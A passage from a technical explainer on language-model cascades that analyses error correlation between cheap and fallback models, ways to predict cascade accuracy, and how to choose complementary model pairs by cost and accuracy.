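Both figures describe the same counts, but they can't be swapped between formulas. Using 0.36 as the correlation between hidden levels would predict about 54 joint errors instead of 80. Using 0.68 as the ordinary error correlation would predict about 123, more than the fallback's 100 total errors. The tetrachoric correlation can reach 1 at any error rates, but it assumes that the hidden levels are normally distributed, and it becomes unreliable when one of the four outcomes is very rare.

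For two models, the ordinary correlation and the two error rates are enough to recover the joint error rate:

joint error rate = e_S × e_L + correlation × √[e_S(1 − e_S) × e_L(1 − e_L)]

As the earlier example of two pools showed, figures for each pair of models don't determine how many questions all three get wrong, but they do narrow it to a range. Suppose the operator adds a third model that errs on 150 of the 1,000 questions. It shares 90 errors with the cheap model and 60 with the fallback, and those two still share 80. All three models could then be wrong on anywhere from 40 to 60 questions. A perfect choice among the three could therefore reach between 94% and 96% accuracy, which is two to four points above the two-model limit of 92%.

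More elaborate assumptions about the pairs don't solve the problem. Chen tried a joint distribution that lets failures cluster more strongly than the normal model does, and fitted it to the average overlap between pairs on MATH-500. The fitted distribution predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.6% of problems, half the observed 5.2%.

### Predicting performance from about 300 examples

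Counting outcomes directly is harder in a long chain because few sampled inputs reach the last models. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, Zellinger and Thomson fit a statistical model to about 300 graded examples and use it to predict a cascade's accuracy and cost at any thresholds.

One method first converts each language model's confidence into an estimated probability that its answer is right. It then fits a curve to the distribution of these probabilities, with extra weight at the two ends. The extra weight is needed because some models often report complete certainty, as GPT-4o mini did on 45.7% of MMLU questions.

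Next, they connect each model to the one after it with a copula, a function that describes how two quantities depend on each other, separately from how each varies alone. They use the Gumbel copula and calculate its single parameter from the rank correlation between the two models' confidence. For longer chains, they make the Markov assumption that once the previous model's confidence is known, the confidence of earlier models adds nothing to the prediction.

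For a two-model cascade, the predicted accuracy is

(1 − d) × cheap model's average confidence on kept inputs + d × fallback's average confidence on escalated inputs

The copula gives the last average, the fallback's average confidence on escalated inputs. If the two models tend to be unsure about the same inputs, this average is lower than the fallback's average on all inputs. In the worked example, a fall from 90% on all inputs to 82.75% on escalated ones would reproduce the lost gain of 2.9 points.

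Zellinger and Thomson tested how well the copula described pairs of models on about 1,000 new questions from most of their six benchmarks. Among Llama models, the test detected a mismatch in one of 60 cases, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Among Qwen and OpenAI models, it detected a mismatch in eight of 36 cases, including four of the six pairs on MMLU. This second group includes pairs from the same developer as well as pairs from different developers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pairing models from different families. The Markov assumption also held better in the all-Llama chain, though earlier models still added some information in that chain.

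The curves for single models fitted less well. The test detected a mismatch in 74% of cases, but in only 18.5% after the researchers fitted the curves to the test questions. Much of the misfit therefore came from fitting the curves to a small training sample and then applying them to the test questions. The average mismatch was small, but with so many test questions, even a small mismatch is detectable.

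Errors in the confidence estimates matter more when measuring the lost gain. On average, the estimated probabilities differed from the models' actual accuracy by 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. If the fallback's predicted accuracy on escalated inputs were off by five points at an escalation rate of 40%, the cascade's predicted accuracy would be off by two points. The method also assumes that a given confidence from the fallback corresponds to the same accuracy on escalated inputs as on others. If the fallback is overconfident on questions that are hard for the small model, the prediction will understate the lost gain.

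In *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, Zellinger (2026) tested whether the method produces good thresholds, using all 26 possible cascades of five Llama models. The test measured the error rate averaged over the range of possible costs. With about 300 examples, the method lowered this rate by an average of 1% compared with trying a grid of thresholds. With 30 or fewer, it lowered the rate by 5.6% for cascades of three or more models, although the grid did better on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The small samples were deliberately chosen to include both right and wrong answers from each model, which an operator with only 30 graded inputs couldn't count on having.

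For two-model cascades, the method did about as well as the grid, and Zellinger recommends the grid because it requires no assumptions about how the models' confidence varies together.

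## How should a pair of models be chosen so that their errors differ?

Once an operator has fixed the small model and the threshold, the choice of large model doesn't affect which inputs the cascade escalates or which errors the small model makes on the rest. The cascade is therefore most accurate with the large model that has the lowest error rate on the escalated inputs.

Researchers have hoped that one language model will be right where another is wrong since the first work on these cascades. According to Wang and colleagues, FrugalGPT, a 2023 paper on cutting the cost of language-model calls, reported complementary errors among pairs of models.

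### Two candidate fallbacks for the same cheap model

Suppose the fallback in the 1,000-question example comes from the same family as the cheap model. The operator is considering replacing the fallback with a model that is less accurate overall but comes from another family.

| | Same family | Other family |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | 90% | 88% |
| Fallback's errors on the 400 escalated questions | 69 | 56 |
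| Fallback's errors on the 600 kept questions | 31 | 64 |
| Cheap model's errors on the 600 kept questions | 60 | 60 |
| Cascade accuracy | 87.1% | 88.4% |

The model from the other family makes 20 more errors in total. It makes 33 more on questions that the cascade never sends it but 13 fewer on the questions it receives, so its cascade makes 116 errors instead of 129.

Overall accuracy, the developer's name, and the error correlation are only proxies for the error rate on escalated inputs. Suppose a third candidate gets 30% of questions wrong, and its errors are unrelated to the cheap model's errors or confidence. Its error correlation with the cheap model and its lost gain are both zero, but it would still get 120 of the 400 escalated questions wrong, and the cascade would reach only 82.0% accuracy.

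### A test of choosing by the first model's errors

Kotte (2026), in *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, compared ways of choosing a second model for span taggers, which mark items such as names in a text. The system serves the first tagger's labels and sends the riskiest ones to a person. It uses the second tagger's probabilities only to help decide which labels are risky.

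Kotte used eight types of tagger, each trained three times, to make 576 pairings across three datasets. For each way of choosing a partner, the table gives the share of the best partner's benefit that the choice missed. Kotte selected the new dataset after setting the rule and the criteria for success.

| Partner chosen by | Missed, three datasets | Missed, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first tagger's errors | 18% | 11% |
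| Error correlation | 25% | 24% |
| Rate of disagreement | 29% | 30% |
| Random choice | 30% | 24% |
| Overall quality (F1, which combines precision and recall) | 31% | 26% |
| Second training run of the same model | 54% | 41% |

Choosing the partner with the best overall F1 was no better than choosing at random. The lead over error correlation is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference on the first three datasets includes zero. Another simple measure, the share of words a tagger labels correctly, also missed 18% on those datasets but did worse on the new one.

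How much a second model helps also depends on which model goes first. On a dataset of news text, a tagger built on Google's Gemma improved the risk ranking of one built on XLM-R, an older multilingual model, by 32 points. With the order reversed, the XLM-R tagger improved the Gemma tagger's ranking by only 8 points.

Overall quality became a good guide when one candidate was much better than the other. Kotte applied the English-trained taggers to 51 other language versions of one dataset. XLM-R was much more accurate in most of them and was the better partner there. In Japanese and Chinese, Gemma was more accurate and was the better partner.

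A cascade operator can't copy the rule exactly, because a fallback replaces the cheap model's answers. In the worked example, the cheap model is right on 160 of the 400 escalated questions, and a fallback chosen only for its record on the 240 it gets wrong might get many of those 160 wrong. The operator therefore needs the fallback's error rate on all 400.

### Choosing the cheap model is a different problem

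Replacing the small model changes the errors on inputs that are not escalated, the confidence scores, and which inputs are escalated. Because the large model then receives different inputs, its error rate on escalated inputs also changes, even though the large model itself is the same.

Suppose the operator replaces the 70%-accurate cheap model with a 66%-accurate one that is better at detecting its own errors. At 400 escalations, the new model passes on 306 of its 340 errors and keeps 34. The same 90%-accurate fallback gets 76 of the new set of 400 wrong, up from 69. The cascade therefore makes 110 errors and reaches 89.0% accuracy, 1.9 points higher than before, even though the cheap model is weaker and the lost gain is larger.

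In Zellinger and Thomson's economic evaluation, Qwen3 235B was the fallback for three different first models. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than Llama 3.3 70B, yet it made the best first stage. Each model's confidence score was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Llama 3.1 405B was better at judging its answers, so its cascade escalated more of its errors.

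When latency was ignored, Qwen3 alone was generally a better choice than a cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was the cascade that started with Llama 405B, which beat Qwen3 alone at costs of up to $10,000 per mistake. The $10,000 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it means that the cascade made no more errors than Qwen3 on a test of just 250 questions. At $10,000 per mistake, a single extra error would add $40 to the average cost of a question, far more than the model calls.

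Llama 405B also graded every model's answers in the study. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that this may have made its self-assessment look better, but they expect the effect to be small because the grader was given the reference answer.

Llama 405B also had the higher list price, at $3.00 per million output tokens compared with $0.88 for Qwen3. But reasoning models such as Qwen3 write much longer outputs, so an operator has to compare the cost per question.

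### Escalating to a less accurate model

A fallback model can be worse than the first model overall and still be better on the inputs it receives. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) tested this by having models decide whether sentences from medical case reports describe an adverse drug event (harm from a medicine). The first model was BioBERT, a small classifier pretrained on biomedical text, and the fallback was the general-purpose GPT-5-nano.

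BioBERT was right on 94.8% of 500 test sentences and GPT-5-nano on 83.4%. The cascade escalated 7% of the sentences and reached 95.8% accuracy. Escalating 7% at random would have lowered accuracy to 93.8%.

The two models tend to make opposite mistakes. BioBERT rarely reports an event that isn't there but misses 12% of real ones, particularly when the wording is hedged, as in "may be related to the medication". GPT-5-nano misses only 5% but raises many false alarms. The escalation rule used BioBERT's uncertainty and features of the text, such as its length and whether it contained explicit causal wording. GPT-5-nano was right on 89% of the sentences escalated to it, above its average, so the lost gain was slightly negative.

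*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports a less successful pair. The models use a clinical trial report to classify a treatment's effect on an outcome as a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. The first model, which has four billion parameters and was trained for this task, was right on 92.7% of 1,218 questions. The fallback, Gemma 4 31B, was not trained for it and was right on 87.5%.

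Escalating the least confident 10% of answers to Gemma gave 93.3% accuracy, and escalating 20% gave 91.7%, about the same as random escalation. Li does not claim an improvement at either rate, because there was no confidence interval for the difference in accuracy from the small model alone.

The published accuracies are enough to calculate how the models compared on the escalated inputs.

| | Drug events | Trial results, 10% escalated | Trial results, 20% escalated |
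|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs escalated | 35 of 500 | 121 of 1,218 | 243 of 1,218 |
| Fallback's accuracy minus the cheap model's, all inputs | −11.4 points | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |
| The same difference, escalated inputs only | +14 points | +7 points | −5 points |
| Change in right answers | +5 | +8 | −12 |

Whether a cascade gains accuracy depends on whether the large model makes fewer errors than the small one on the escalated inputs. Chen also proves that this condition is necessary for a cascade to beat its fallback. In the trial study, Gemma was more accurate than the small model only on the questions where the small model was least confident. On the next 122 questions, Gemma got 20 fewer right. When 20% of questions were escalated, Gemma was wrong on 31% of them and the small model on 26%.

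Based on the published accuracies, GPT-5-nano could rescue 10 of the 500 sentences in the drug-event study and harm 67, while Gemma could rescue 37 of the 1,218 questions in the trial study and harm 100. Rescues were therefore rarer in the drug-event study and harms more common, but its escalation rule did better because it sent GPT-5-nano the kind of sentence that model handles well. In the trial study, both models read the same shortened article, and a learned rule did no better than confidence alone.

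The two results are also closer than their conclusions suggest, since both are compatible with a small gain at a low escalation rate and neither establishes one. The clinical gain is only five sentences, reported without a confidence interval. Even if escalation corrected five sentences and made none worse, five changes would all go the same way by chance one time in 16. The clinical paper's error breakdown also conflicts with its reported accuracy, since it lists 36 errors after escalation when an accuracy of 95.8% leaves 21.

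### How much accuracy to give up for different errors

Chen tested the trade-off between accuracy and variety in majority votes, using all 455 possible groups of three from the pool of 15 models. Two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one, and the vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 points on MMLU-Pro and by 2 points on the easy mix.

Chen then limited the comparison to six models of broadly similar accuracy, from 74% to 86.5%, and compared voting among different models with voting among repeated samples from the best model. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from the same model. With three answers per vote, voting among different models was more accurate by an average of 2.7 points over 60 ways of dividing the samples, with gains ranging from 1.0 to 5.0 points.

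This supports choosing varied models when their accuracy is similar, but the evidence comes from one group of models. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more closely correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Another way of combining the results also gave a smaller, nonsignificant gain.

Results about voting apply only partly to cascades, because a cascade doesn't need a majority of its models to be right. Suppose three models with independent errors have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. At least two of them are right on 86.8% of questions, so a vote that is correct only in those cases does worse than the best model alone. A cascade that starts with one 70% model and escalates 400 of 1,000 questions to the 90% model reaches 90.0% accuracy, as shown in the earlier table for independent errors. The weak model can't outvote the strong one because the cascade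 discards the weak model's answer when it escalates a question.

A vote also depends on how the models' errors overlap across all inputs, while a fallback model's errors matter only on escalated inputs. Chen's 2.7-point result is therefore evidence that different errors are useful, but it doesn't show how much a cascade would gain from a more varied pair.

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) directly tested cascades of similarly accurate models. It paired two image classifiers that were each right about 82% of the time and reported a peak accuracy of up to 90%. Reaching 90% would require that both models be wrong on at most 10% of images and that the rule pick the right model almost every time only one was right. A peak across thresholds is also optimistic, for the same reason as the oracle thresholds in the rubric study.

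### Practical ways to get different errors

Pairing models from different developers is the easiest option to try, since it may only require changing a model name in the software. The expected benefit is small, because Chen found that errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers than between models from the same developer. Using a different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeated the confident errors of classifiers that work quite differently.

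A specialist fallback helps if the escalation rule can recognise inputs from the specialist's field, as with the dog classifier in Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiments. The clinical study used the reverse order, with a specialist first and a generalist as the fallback. That order suits a service whose inputs mostly come from one field, because the specialist handles most of them cheaply.

Search gives a fallback model facts that neither model learned in training, and running code lets it calculate instead of relying on mental arithmetic. Both address a cause of shared errors directly, while choosing a model from a different developer may not. Extra information helps only if it differs from what the small model saw. In the trial study, a word-matching program cut each article to 6,144 tokens, and both models read the result. If the program left out the passage with the answer, neither model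 could find it. A fallback that read the whole article would avoid that shared error, though Li didn't test one.

Escalated questions can also go to a person, who doesn't share a language model's training data but costs more and also struggles with hard inputs. Suppose the cascade refers all 400 escalated questions to a person who charges 100 units per question and is right 95% of the time. At the earlier prices, it then makes 80 errors instead of 129 and costs 36,000 units more. That is about 735 units for each error avoided, too much for an operator who would pay 300. The earlier rule makes better use of the person's time because it refers only the questions that both models are likely to get wrong.

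*Training one model on the other's errors.* An operator who can fine-tune the fallback could give it extra practice on inputs that the cheap model gets wrong. The graded sample already identifies these inputs, and they would resemble the ones the fallback will receive. However, the answer key is wrong more often on inputs that both models appear to get wrong, so the fallback might learn the key's mistakes. The extra training could also make the fallback worse on inputs that the cheap model gets right, some of which the cascade still escalates. Distilling the cheap model from the fallback works against the aim of making their errors differ.

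*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) shows that training can at least make models differ in when they decline to answer. It trained models on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers, and those with higher penalties declined more often. A cascade asked the most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one whenever a model declined. With four models, the cascade answered 88.5% of the puzzles correctly and left 4.6% unanswered, so about 7% were wrong. The training didn't target the other models' mistakes, so the result doesn't show that training on those mistakes would work.

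### A selection procedure

An operator can record every candidate's answers once and use them to compare many pairs without running each cascade. With four cheap models and five fallbacks, nine sets of answers are enough to compare all 20 pairs.

1. Set the budget and the price of an error, and drop any model that could not fit. Kotte also recommends fixing the budget before looking for the most complementary model.
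2. Run every candidate on a random sample of real inputs and grade the answers, as when measuring the lost gain.
3. Divide the sample into two parts. On the first part, try every pair at every threshold and calculate its accuracy and cost.
4. Choose the pair and threshold with the lowest total cost, counting errors at their price. Include each single model as a competitor.
5. Measure the chosen cascade on the second part, next to the best single model and the runner-up.
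6. Repeat the comparison when a developer updates either model or the mix of inputs changes.

Trying every threshold for each pair is fairer than keeping the current threshold, because a better fallback model may justify more escalations. Using the second part of the sample avoids the inflated results that oracle thresholds give.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* uses a different criterion for step 4. It discards any threshold for which another is both cheaper and more accurate, then picks the cheapest remaining threshold whose kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, is within 0.02 of the large model's. This suits an operator who wants to save money without a noticeable loss of quality and can't estimate how much an error costs.

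For an operator who can, the total cost per question is

total cost = cheap model's cost + d × fallback's cost + price of error × cascade error rate

The next table applies this to the example, where a call to the cheap model costs one unit and a call to either fallback costs ten. For a single model, the total is its cost per call plus the cost of its errors.

| System | Accuracy | Total cost, error price 100 | Total cost, error price 300 | Total cost, error price 1,000 |
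|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 70.0% | 31.0 | 91.0 | 301 |
| Cascade, same-family fallback | 87.1% | 17.9 | 43.7 | 134 |
| Cascade, other-family fallback | 88.4% | 16.6 | 39.8 | 121 |
| Same-family fallback alone | 90.0% | 20.0 | 40.0 | 110 |
| Other-family fallback alone | 88.0% | 22.0 | 46.0 | 130 |

At every error price, the other-family model is the better fallback in a cascade, even though the same-family model is better when used alone. At an error price of 300, the best cascade and the best single model cost almost the same. The other-family model would still be worth using as the fallback at that error price if it cost up to about 19.7 units per call, because its 13 fewer errors per 1,000 questions save 3.9 units per question. At an error price of 1,000, the operator should send every question to the same-family model instead of using a cascade.

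The sample has to be large enough to tell the two fallbacks apart. Suppose that, of 400 escalated questions, both models are wrong on 40, the same-family model alone is wrong on 29, and the other-family model alone is wrong on 16. The same-family model makes 13 more errors, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about zero to 26. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 830 escalated questions, or roughly 2,100 questions in total at a 40% escalation rate. Kotte found that about 100 labelled errors of the first model were enough to make a useful choice of partner. Collecting that many means grading about 330 inputs if the first model errs on 30% of them, or 2,000 if it errs on 5%.

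If the sample can't separate two pairs, the operator can take the one that costs less to run.
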